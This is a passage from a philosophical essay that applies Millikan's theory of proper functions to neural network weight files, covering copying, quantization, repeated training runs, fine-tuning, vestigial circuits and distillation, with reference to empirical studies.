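The derived route alone does not settle whether a trained model's function is to please judges or to give true answers. Gradient descent works with any error measure, so when the measure consists of judges' preferences, its adapted function is to produce a model whose answers the judges prefer. But engineers also copy larger procedures, such as collecting judgments about accuracy and tuning a model on them. If laboratories adopted that procedure because the tuned models gave more true answers, the next model inherits giving true answers as part of its function. If they adopted it because users liked the tuned models better, the next model inherits the function of being liked, and giving true answers is at most a means to that.

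## Exact, compressed and recreated copies of a weight file

In 2026 the company Gensyn published OPEN-1B, a small language model, along with everything used to make it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that they trained it on 400 billion tokens of text in about a month, using 48 graphics processors (GPUs). Its 1.61 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fill a file of about 3.2 gigabytes, which anyone can download.

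Suppose a company downloads the file and runs the model on a thousand machines. The numbers leave the publisher's server as pulses of light in a cable and are stored as electric charges on the company's disk. Each machine then reads them into its own memory, and from there into a GPU. The numbers pass Millikan's test at every stage. If the millionth weight on the server had been 0.32 instead of 0.31, the cable would have carried 0.32, and the disk and all thousand GPUs would now hold it. Only the sequence of numbers carries over, since its physical form changes along the way and each disk stores the file in a different place.

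The thousand machines copy the file on the disk, not one another. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on Millikan's 1984 book, makes the same point about mass-produced goods, which are copied from a prototype and not from the previous item on the production line. The thousand copies still form one first-order family.

Download programs often compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and discard the copy if its hash differs from the published one. This is a kind of selection, but it only tests whether the copy matches the original, so an exact copy of a useless model passes too.

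A copy of a weight file reproduces only the weights, so two exact copies can give different outputs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested image generators by giving them the same request and the same seed, the number that fixes their random choices. With SDXL, all 16 images made in a batch with others differed from the images made singly, although repeating an identical run gave an identical image. Copies whose outputs differ in this way can still share a function, just as hearts with small differences do.

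### Whether spreading is a kind of selection

Training left a gap in the case for functions, because a network's earlier versions had no rivals. Selection by users may fill that gap, since people try out models, keep and recommend the ones that work, and drop the others. Millikan's theory allows non-living things to get functions from this kind of history. In *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014), she rejects as a misunderstanding the idea that all proper functions come from the selection of genes. So if people copied a spam filter because earlier copies caught spam, catching spam looks like a direct proper function of the later copies.

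A new user's weight file meets the condition about ancestors only if what a file does includes the work of its copies. The new file is copied from one on the publisher's server, which answers no questions itself. Users' machines load copies into memory, and those copies answer the questions, but they disappear when the machines shut down and leave no copies of their own. Similarly, the copy of a gene in a heart muscle cell helps keep the heart beating, but only the copies in eggs and sperm reach the next generation. The gene still has a function, because what it does includes what its copies in the body do. On the same reading, what the server's file does includes the work of the copies that users load from it.

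There are many rival models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 2,556,240 model records on Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing models, on 3 February 2026. Many of these models descend from others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models and shows that some have many descendants. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives. These trees mostly record changed copies, since downloading a model without altering it creates no new entry.

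Having many descendants does not show that a model was selected for doing its job. When a few seeds reach an island, the plants that later cover it share those seeds' traits, whether or not the traits helped, which biologists call a founder effect. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) analysed about three million recorded links between parent and child models and found founder effects in how models came to handle images as well as text. Users also pick a model because a tutorial uses it, its licence is generous, or it is small enough for their computer. None of these reasons gives the copies the function of answering correctly.

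OPEN-1B scored 50.1 on a ten-task average that Donaghy and colleagues report, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text. Someone who only wanted good answers would have little reason to choose OPEN-1B. Its attraction is that anyone can check how it was made. If that is why people copy it, the copies exist because their weights match a published training run, and their function is to be checked. They might also answer questions, but that would be a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

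Selection by copying also works on whole files. A user who keeps a spam filter because of its results keeps every circuit in it, including leftovers from training that do nothing. The circuit for mismatched links can still meet Millikan's conditions if filters with such a circuit caught more spam and spread for that reason. Showing this would require comparing filters that differ in little else, and published models usually differ in almost everything, so the argument is stronger for the model as a whole than for its parts.

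Philosophers also dispute whether selection explains anything about an individual. Matthen presents an argument by Elliott Sober. Suppose that tigers without stripes starved because their prey saw them coming. This explains why most tigers are striped, but Sober denies that it explains why any particular tiger is, since that tiger got its stripes from striped ancestors. Matthen has argued against him. Sober's objection is weaker for weight files. A copy has the numbers it has because the original had them, as Sober would expect. But when an administrator installs a filter because it worked elsewhere, the filter's earlier performance explains why this particular copy exists, and Millikan's third condition requires only that.

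*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a model that reproduces by copying its weight file cannot evolve, because exact copies provide no variation. That is true within a lineage of exact copies and limits what selection can build, but selection can still act among lineages that already differ. For example, growers propagate an apple variety by grafting cuttings, so its trees are nearly exact copies of the first, but growers still chose that variety over others for its fruit.

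### The first file

The apple comparison also raises a problem for the view that networks get functions only by being copied. The first tree of an apple variety may have grown from a discarded pip. If the variety's fruit gets its function of being good to eat from growers' choices, the first tree's fruit lacked this function, but the fruit of its grafted copies has it. Likewise, if networks got functions only by being copied, the first file of a trained spam filter would have no function, while its thousandth copy, with exactly the same numbers, would have the function of catching spam.

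It is unclear which file is the first, because OPEN-1B's final weights first existed in the memory of the training machines after step 80,957, and the file is already a copy of them. If the engineers had tested several candidates and saved only the one that worked best, the saved file could have a direct function at once by Millikan's definition, since it would exist because its model outperformed rivals. Moving a file to another disk also makes a copy and deletes the original, whereas moving it to another folder on the same disk usually changes only an index entry. It would be strange if an engineer could give a network a purpose by moving its file to another disk rather than to another folder.

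This result is strange only if copying is the sole source of function. If the first file gets functions from its makers' intentions, or from a learning algorithm that people copied for its results, then it has a purpose before anyone copies it. Copying can add a different purpose. For example, a model trained to continue text may spread because it writes useful computer code. Its later copies would then have the direct function of writing code, which the first file did not have. Two identical files would still differ in function, but this is less surprising, because things often stay in circulation for a use other than their original one.

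### Backups and damaged copies

Backup programs copy files without regard to what they do, so a working spam filter is copied along with a failed one and a folder of photographs. The backup of the working filter can still exist because of what the filter does, just as genes have functions even though a dividing cell copies useful and useless DNA alike. In both cases, selection happens elsewhere in the history. The working filter was on the disk to be backed up because earlier copies of it caught spam, which is an indirect explanation of the kind that Millikan's third condition allows. The backup of the failed filter can't be explained this way, because the filter has no history of catching spam.

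Every file in the backup also has a function that doesn't depend on its content. People keep backup programs because the copies can replace lost originals, so each copy has the derived function of replacing its original. Similarly, the training program for OPEN-1B saved the weights every 100 steps, however well the network was doing. Engineering problems interrupted the run, which took seven segments, and each new segment started from the latest saved weights. Those files served their purpose, although the network may still have been poor at predicting text.

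Copying can also introduce errors. In the 16-bit format that OPEN-1B uses, one bit of each weight gives its sign, eight give its scale and seven give its digits. If an error flips the last digit bit of a weight of 0.31, the weight changes by about 0.002, and probably nobody will notice. If it flips the leading scale bit, the weight becomes roughly 10³⁸, and the network will probably produce nonsense. In both cases, all but one of the 1.61 billion weights are correct. So counting matching weights does not settle whether the file with the second error is a malfunctioning spam filter or no longer a spam filter at all.

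Millikan's two kinds of family seem to give different answers about damaged copies. A file that has lost the character that made its predecessors successful would drop out of a first-order family, so the worse the damage, the less reason there would be to call the file defective. Higher-order families can include defective members, because membership depends on the producer having made them in the course of its job. People have kept using copying programs because the copies can do what the originals did, so a garbled file that such a program made while doing that job can still have the original's function, as a malformed heart has the function of pumping. This applies Millikan's definitions to a case she does not discuss.

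A copy's membership in the family becomes vague if the program making it partly fails, and Millikan places all borderline cases here. This happens, for example, when a transfer breaks off after one per cent of the file. Later damage raises no such doubt. If a disk corrupts a file that has worked for years, the file was a full member of its family when the program made it, and it is now like a heart that has become diseased.

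Historical kinds can include exceptions because their members are alike through a common history. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (2021), Millikan contrasts these kinds, such as cats, with kinds such as silver, whose members are alike because of a shared inner nature. A Manx cat is still a cat even though it has no tail. If spam filters were like silver, the corrupted file would not be one. On Cummins's account, the file has lost the function of catching spam, just as a heart that cannot pump has lost the function of pumping.

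### Rounding

People often shrink weight files so that a model fits on a cheaper machine or runs faster. The usual method, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a limited set of values. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns, eight bits have 256 and four bits have 16.

If a compressed copy rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.05, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.30. The copy would be the same if the original weight had been 0.32, but a weight of 0.33 would have become 0.35. The copy therefore reproduces the original only to a certain resolution. It inherits from the 0.31 only the property of lying between 0.275 and 0.325. Two different models can have the same rounded copy, and then only the copy's history shows which of them it came from.

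Wider spacing between the allowed values preserves less of the original. If the values were 10 apart, every weight in an ordinary network would become 0, and the result would reproduce nothing. A continuous range of cases lies between this blank file and an exact copy, and the number of bits doesn't determine where inheritance ends. By Millikan's definition, that depends on whether the features that made the earlier copies successful survive. A circuit that works as long as one weight is clearly larger than another will usually survive coarse rounding, while a circuit that depends on the difference between 0.31 and 0.32 won't survive steps of 0.05. Even if such a circuit is lost, the rounded file may keep its function, because people use rounding programs to make smaller files that do the same job, and a file that does the job badly is a defective product of such a program.

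Unusually, Donaghy and colleagues stored OPEN-1B's weights in 16 bits during training but rounded most of them to 8 bits whenever the network ran. For those weights, the extra precision only affected when a slow change would move them to the next rounded value. An 8-bit copy with the same spacing between values therefore preserves nearly everything that ever contributed to the network's predictions. If a model was trained without such rounding, its rounded weights are values that no earlier version used.

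How much rounding a model's weights changes its behaviour depends on what one measures. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) gave chat models 562 prompts and compared the safety labels a judge assigned to their replies. When the program always chose the most probable token, running the same weights twice gave the same replies. Rounding to 8 bits changed the wording of most replies and flipped between 3% and 10% of the labels, but the overall proportion of each label hardly changed because flips in the two directions largely cancelled out. At 4 bits, about twice as many labels flipped.

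Replies differ even without rounding, because chat programs usually choose among probable tokens at random. Two such runs of the unrounded model Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, and an unrounded run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so in this respect the rounded Llama behaved like another sample from the original. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, the labels of the 4-bit version varied more from run to run than those of the original.

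*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that rounded models changed individual answers at every bit level, even where accuracy did not reveal the change. These changes aren't purely random. *TempQuant* (2026) found that a 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B spread its probabilities over more tokens, as if its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had been raised from 0.6 to 0.74. Adding random errors of the same size to the original model's token scores did not have this effect.

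Rounding can also preserve weights without preserving the behaviour they support. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had come to favour pandas through further training. Rounding preserved more than 99% of the changes this training had made to the weights. But rounding only the output layer to 3 bits reduced the models' preference for pandas from 53–56% to 41–42%, even though the further training had not changed that layer. The same rounding left the base model at about 17%. The parts that carried the preference were intact, but the output layer, which turns their signals into words, had become too coarse. If a circuit in this position had a function, it would keep that function and be copied perfectly, but it would fail because its surroundings were no longer those in which its predecessors had worked.

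### The same numbers from a second training run

Two weight files can also match because someone trained the same network twice. Ordinarily the files differ, even with the same data and the same random choices, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. GPUs of different types split long sums differently, and over many training steps the tiny discrepancies grow until the files differ throughout.

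*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for a second party to repeat a training run and check that the first did what it claimed. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round regularly, which removes most discrepancies. Rounding alone fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With steps of 0.05, 0.3249 on one machine becomes 0.30 and 0.3251 on the other becomes 0.35. The first party therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the second party rounds the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, and for an image classifier.

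Later methods don't need such a record. *CertiSum* (2026) trained the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the resulting weights had the same hash. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum in OPEN-1B's training, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit by bit.

A repeated run does not reproduce the first by Millikan's test. Both sets of weights come from the same data and instructions, but a stray error that changed a weight at the end of the first run would not have changed the second. An audit depends on this independence, because an auditor who copied the weights would get a perfect match without checking anything. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the second run copies the first run's rounding directions in a few close cases, but the weights as a whole are still not copies.

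The restarts of OPEN-1B's training produced pairs of this kind. After an interruption, the program went back to the last saved weights and repeated the steps that had followed them. The engineers used hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results. Each of these steps therefore produced two identical sets of weights at different times, and only the later set is an ancestor of the released model.

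When someone repeats a training run, neither file is copied from the other, but the two have more in common than a trained file has with a randomly written one. Copies of the same program produced both files from copies of the same data while doing the same job, so the two networks belong to a higher-order family, as the hearts of identical twins do. The second file gets whatever function the first got from its training, and gets it in the same way. But it does not share the functions that copies of the first file acquired by spreading among users. If someone repeats the run because the first model was a success, that success helps explain why the second file exists, but the person copied the training recipe rather than the file.

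### Copying without reading the file

Someone may also be able to work out some or all of a network's weights from its outputs. For example, if a network only multiplies its input by a single weight, and an input of 1 gives 0.31, the weight is 0.31. Networks with more weights require more inputs and much harder calculations, and in large models the method may recover only some of the weights.

Weights recovered like this pass Millikan's test even though nobody has read the file, because if the weight had been 0.32, the answer and the reconstruction would have been 0.32 too. But they may preserve different features than an ordinary copy does. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and an input of 1 gives 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and querying the network can't show which. The reconstruction reproduces only the product of the weights. In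 general, a reconstruction inherits the features of the weights that affect the answers, which are the features that matter to most functions.

The numbers in a reconstruction depend on the original's, as a photocopy's do. The dependence is weaker in a network that outputs its own weights. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network with 20,100 weights to output the value of any weight given its position. (A quine is a computer program that prints its own code.) The sum of squared differences between the weights and the network's outputs started at 90.16, and ordinary training reduced it only to 32.10. Alternating training with regeneration, a step that replaces all the weights with the network's own outputs, reduced it to 0.86 after ten rounds, a root-mean-square error of 0.0065 per weight.

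A computer copies a file by reading each number and writing it down again. Chang and Lipson's network instead gives answers that training has brought close to its weights, without reading them, much as a person can recite a phone number from memory. If someone changed the written number, the person would still recite the old one. Similarly, if someone changed one of the network's weights from 0.31 to 0.41, nothing would make the answer for that position rise by 0.1, and the answers for other positions would shift too, because the weight is used to calculate them. The answers are close to the weights because training moved them towards the values that the weights had at the time.

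Regeneration without training led the network to a solution in which every weight is 0. This network outputs 0 for every position, so its error is zero. But if one weight were 0.1 and all the others 0, the network would still output 0 for that weight, so the all-zero network's outputs match its weights without reproducing them.

*Neural Network Quine* also describes a network that had to recognise handwritten digits as well as output its own weights. It got 90.41% of the digits right, compared with 96.33% for an otherwise identical network that did not have to copy itself, and its copies got worse with further training. Ordinary copying involves no such conflict, because a separate program copies the weights and the network only has to be worth copying. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) questions whether these networks truly replicate themselves. One reason is that the network also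 relies on a table of fixed random numbers, with 100 entries for every weight, which it does not output, so whoever builds the copy has to supply the table.

Hintze's small language models come closer to biological reproduction. Each model writes out a 1,791-character program. When a computer runs the program, it builds a new network and trains it on the program's own text until the network can write out that text too. In Millikan's terms, the texts, like genes, form a first-order family because each derives its wording from an earlier one. The networks, like hearts, form a higher-order family because each generation trains its own weights instead of copying them.

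In each of three generations, Hintze had the network write 20 texts, of which 14 or 15 were exact and the rest fatally flawed. One flawed text saved its network as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the next stage could not find it. Texts in this line exist because earlier ones led to working networks, so leading to a working network is something they are for, and the flawed text failed at it. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program, one text changed the word "ever" to "evs." and all 20 of its offspring had the same error. The altered word was copied faithfully but has no function.

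Selection in these experiments favoured lower error rates, and Hintze notes that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own rate to zero. On Millikan's theory, a lineage that did so would keep the functions it already had and could still gain new ones if its members began to spread because of something else they did.

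## Fine-tuned models

To fine-tune a model, an engineer copies its weight file and trains the copy further, usually on far fewer examples than the original was trained on and often for a different task. The fine-tuned model might therefore keep the original's functions, acquire new ones, or both.

The network with a single weight shows how copying and training mix. Its wanted output was 2, and its weight settled at 2. Now an engineer trains a copy on examples whose wanted output is 3. At the original learning rate of 0.05, the copy's weight would reach 2.99 after 44 steps, and almost nothing of its starting value would remain. But engineers usually fine-tune more gently. According to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, the learning rate is often between a tenth and a thousandth of its average in pre-training.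 At a tenth, one step gives

w′ = 0.99w + 0.03

and 44 steps take the weight only from 2 to 2.36. If the original weight had been 2.1, the copy would have ended at 2.42, so about 64% of any difference in the original carries over. By Millikan's test, the fine-tuned weight partly reproduces the original, and the size of the part depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Some fine-tuning methods preserve more of the parent model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves every original weight unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which the program adds to the originals. The new model therefore contains an exact copy of its parent. The extra numbers could still stop an old circuit from working, so researchers have to check what the circuits do.

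### A circuit in four models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the circuit that Llama-7B uses to recall which object is in which box. After reading that the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box Q, for example, the model should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". They then looked for the circuit in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA. Prakash and colleagues made the third, FLoat-7B, by fine-tuning all of Llama's weights on Goat's training data.

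The researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the text to another. They ran Llama on a puzzle about objects in boxes and on a scrambled version of it, replaced the signal between two heads with the one from the scrambled run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Working backwards from the answer, they found 90 heads that mattered. They then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. Some of these heads find the wanted object's position in the text and pass it on, and others fetch the object from that position. The circuit mainly tracks positions in the text rather than the names of boxes.

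Prakash and colleagues tested the same 72 heads in the descendants by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. Each of the 500 puzzles had seven boxes, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
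| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost no puzzles right. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the original heads. When the researchers gave Llama the output of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat, Llama did as well on the puzzles as those two models.

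If pre-training gave Llama's circuit the function of keeping track of objects, Goat's circuit inherits that function, because it reproduces Llama's circuit and its ancestors did that job. But Goat's gain of 16 percentage points is odd, because nobody trained Goat on the box puzzles. Perhaps fine-tuning strengthened the fetching heads because they also fetch the right number in a calculation. One could then say that the heads have a second function, but Millikan's relational functions allow a simpler description. The heads' function may always have been to fetch whatever item the text calls for, whether an apple or a number, and Goat's heads may just do this better. We can't tell from the experiment which description is right, since it covers only the box puzzles. Prakash and colleagues also say that more tasks and models need to be tested to find out whether circuits typically survive fine-tuning.

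### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Sometimes a model stops doing something after fine-tuning even though it still has the circuit for it. Jain and colleagues studied this in small networks trained to count letters in strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter *a* and 0.1% were about the letter *b*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*s, on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*s. A network could therefore get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one. The networks seem to have done something like this, since they did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it.

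When a network had been fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 of its neurons restored its ability to count *a*s and reduced its performance on *b*s. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability. They could also still use probes to decode the number of *a*s from the network's activations about as well as before, except in a network fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates whose old ability was of little real use for the new task.

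The circuit for *a*s seems to have both an old function and a new one. Pre-training shaped it to count *a*s, and fine-tuning then built a wrapper that uses its count to work out the number of *b*s. On the derived route, which holds that a network gets its functions from the learning algorithm, the wrapper has the function of helping to count *b*s. It performs this function only on strings that follow the pattern, so on other strings it makes mistakes about *b*s even if the circuit inside it counts *a*s perfectly.

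Old and new functions can also conflict. Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After one such treatment, a classifier found twists in 12% of the model's stories, the same rate as for a control model never trained on twists, so by this measure the treatment had worked. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the treated model's stories had one, against 31% of the control's, and after 300 steps, 69% against 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The percentages for some other treatments fluctuate, in one case from 88% to 50% and back to 75%, so the individual figures are rough, but the treated models were ahead at 30 steps in every case.

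On Millikan's definitions, the treated model could contain a circuit whose function is to write twists, even though the function of the whole model is to write stories without them. These functions are compatible, just as a gun can have a trigger for firing it and a safety catch for preventing that. Jain and colleagues worry that engineers who fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose may remove a safeguard of this kind without noticing.

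### Changes in the deeper layers

Fine-tuning can also greatly change a network's activations. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small networks on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom, such as "Who took a walk?". They compared each network's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry and near 0 when they are unrelated. The early layers hardly changed, but in the deeper layers the measure fell to between 0.25 and 0.49.

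The networks had nevertheless learned something about these roles from Wikipedia. The largest, with 57 million weights outside its word table, scored 65.8 out of 100 after full fine-tuning. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze its layers and trained only the word table and the part that picks out the answer, it scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 for a network whose frozen layers were random. Pre-training therefore accounted for nearly half of full fine-tuning's gain over the random network. In the smallest network it accounted for 60%.

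The retrained word table could account for some of this, so Griffiths and Musolesi also trained probes on each layer before the networks had any training on roles. The probes scored between 10 and 26, but they had only 500 training examples, so these scores aren't comparable with the others. In a stricter control, Griffiths and Musolesi kept the word table fixed as well, apart from one separator symbol. Pre-training still made a statistically significant difference in the two larger networks, so those two are the best evidence that the information was there beforehand.

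These results are compatible with the survival of Llama's circuit. The geometry measure compares whole layers, whereas the circuit consists of 72 of Llama's 1,024 heads, and a layer can change a lot while a few of its heads keep doing the same thing. The networks also differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, and Griffiths and Musolesi trained theirs for a new kind of output.

They also found that some neurons in the pre-trained networks responded especially to the doer of an action, and that these neurons could hinder a network after fine-tuning. Deleting them before fine-tuning lowered the smallest network's score on questions about doers by 2.9 points but raised the largest network's score by 14.4. Each figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs with two other families of models showed the same shift from helping to hindering. If pre-training gave these neurons the function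 of marking the doer, it is unclear whether they still have it in a network that does better without them.

### Circuits with nothing left to do

Vestigial organs raise the same problem in biology. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which in distant ancestors housed bacteria that broke down cellulose. Humans no longer need to digest cellulose, and biologists regard vestigial organs as standard examples of traits without a function. But Schwartz (1999) points out in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that Millikan's definition puts no limit on how long ago the selection took place. Read this way, the definition implies that the appendix still has the function of digesting cellulose and is malfunctioning, like a malformed heart.

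Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of 1994 avoids this result. He keeps Millikan's idea of a family whose members copy properties from earlier ones, but adds two requirements. The members must be parts of "biologically real systems", and they must exist now partly because past members succeeded under selection in the *recent* past. F is their function if those past members succeeded because their copied properties let them do F, which contributed to the fitness of the systems they were part of. The appendix has no function because it has done nothing lately that selection favoured. The theory also handles traits whose functions have changed. Bones, for instance, may first have spread as stores of phosphate, but recent selection has presumably favoured them for holding bodies up.

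Taken literally, the first requirement excludes neural networks. Without that requirement, the theory can be applied to a copy of the spam filter that a bank fine-tunes to sort its customers' letters into complaints and enquiries. None of these letters contains a link, so the circuit for mismatched links never responds and never affects the error. Its slopes are therefore zero, and training doesn't change it. The circuit still has the function of marking mismatched links on Millikan's definition, but on Godfrey-Smith's it has lost that function if only the fine-tuning counts as recent.

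It is not obvious whether a circuit left idle by fine-tuning becomes vestigial. Paul Griffiths, quoted by Schwartz, suggested that the relevant period must be long enough for a useless trait to have degenerated noticeably, given the population size and mutation rate. An idle circuit gets no mutations, but the penalty on large weights shrinks it. Griffiths and Musolesi set this penalty to 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.00001, each step would then remove one ten-millionth of an idle weight. The weight would lose about 0.1% after 10,000 steps and half after almost seven million. By this measure, most fine-tuning runs are far too short to make a completely idle circuit vestigial. Circuits that share weights with the new task can degenerate much faster, because training changes those weights for other reasons.

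Schwartz's objection to the modern history theory is that a useful trait can persist without recent selection for its use. There may have been no variation for selection to act on, or selection may have preserved the trait for something else. For example, the gene Syk is useful in the immune system, but most mice bred without it died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its role in blood vessel development instead. Schwartz adds that biologists rarely have the data to rule out such possibilities, so on the modern history theory they could hardly ever be sure what an organ is for.

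This last complaint matters less for neural networks, because an engineer who has kept the training data and the saved weights can calculate whether any step of fine-tuning would have corrected a change in a given circuit. But one should expect any circuit that the new examples do not involve to persist without selection, a possibility Godfrey-Smith admits when he mentions "various kinds of inertia".

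Schwartz's own proposal is the "continuing usefulness" account. A trait has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, however long ago, and it has recently contributed to survival and reproduction by doing F. Buller also argues for what he calls a weak version of the historical theory, which differs from the strong version in the role it gives to selection. If pre-training gave a circuit its function, and only the time since the copying counts as recent, the first three theories give these verdicts on whether the circuit still has it:

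| The circuit since the copying | Millikan | Godfrey-Smith | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| is useful, and fine-tuning has preserved it for that | yes | yes | yes |
| is useful, but has persisted by inertia | yes | no | yes |
| has been idle | yes | no | no |

The letter-counting networks make it harder to choose between the theories. When a few neurons are deleted, a fine-tuned network again gives the number of *a*s as its answer. On Millikan's theory, it is performing its original function again. On the other two, if fine-tuning lasted long enough to remove that function, the network's first correct answer after the deletion does not perform a function. The circuit for *a*s was apparently used throughout fine-tuning, but only to work out the number of *b*s, and giving the number of *a*s as the answer had not been useful recently. This loss of function is easier to accept for an eye that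 has degenerated over thousands of generations in a cave than for an ability that returns as soon as an obstacle is removed. Millikan's theory seems better here, because the network's original function explains why it can count *a*s at all. The modern history theory better explains why the bank has no reason to repair its copy of the link circuit if it breaks.

### What a family tree shows

To judge whether a model inherited a function, we need to know which model it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces the ancestry of models on Hugging Face using information entered by their publishers. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 rounded. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Some other lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

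The study also measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, such as the licence, languages and task that a publisher lists, rather than their weights. Related models had more similar metadata than random pairs, but models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation in asexual reproduction would produce the opposite, so the study infers that fine-tuning changes models quickly and in similar directions. Some of the resemblance may come from elsewhere. Software writes many of the descriptions, and about 30% of derived models have a description that contains the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Siblings can also carry a tag naming their common parent, which the parent does not have, and this tag would have made siblings look more alike if the comparison included it. By Millikan's test, features that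 come from the publishing software are not inherited from the parent model.

The listed task changed on 23% of the links between parent and descendant. This is some evidence about deployment functions, since the entry describes the model's job to users. But the categories are broad. Llama and Goat could have the same entry because both generate text, even though Goat's makers trained it for arithmetic. A changed entry also doesn't show that a circuit is gone, since Goat kept the circuit for finding apples in boxes even though its makers gave it a new job.

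The trees also include only the descent that publishers report. When a publisher reports nothing, the weights can provide evidence. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's outputs, so two training runs from different random starts will usually put similar neurons in different places. If two weight files have similar numbers in the same positions throughout, one probably comes from the other, or both come from a common ancestor. But repeating a training run with the same starting values can also produce matching files without any copying.

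Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its neurons before publishing it. Comparing the two files by position would then fail, but every number in the shuffled file would still depend on a number in the original, so the shuffled file would inherit whatever functions an ordinary copy inherits.

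## Distilled models

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. Distillation instead trains a new network, the student, on the answers of an existing network, the teacher, without using the teacher's weights. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that is cheap to run and does nearly as well as a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

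### Learning from probabilities

Suppose a spam filter sorts messages into spam, newsletters and personal mail. For each message, it calculates a score z for each group and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of group i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + exp(z₃/T))

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A fraudulent message dressed up as a shop's newsletter might score 10 for spam, 4 for newsletter and 0 for personal mail. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. Unlike the label "spam", they also show that the message is more like a newsletter than personal mail. But the two small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature. At T = 4, the probabilities become 77%, 17% and 6%.

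The student calculates its own probabilities for the message at the same temperature. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + p₃ log q₃)

A student that gives each group one third has a loss of 1.10. The loss is lowest, at 0.68, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss over many messages. If engineers know the right answers, they often add a term that rewards matching those too, usually with less influence. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

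Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mainly because one number, which sets how readily it answers "3", was too low. With that number raised, it recognised 98.6% of them. They chose the size of the increase using the test images, so this figure is somewhat inflated. Still, the smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

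### Copied answers and new circuits

The student's answers pass Millikan's test for reproduction, because if the teacher had called the fraudulent message a newsletter, training would have moved the student towards the same answer.

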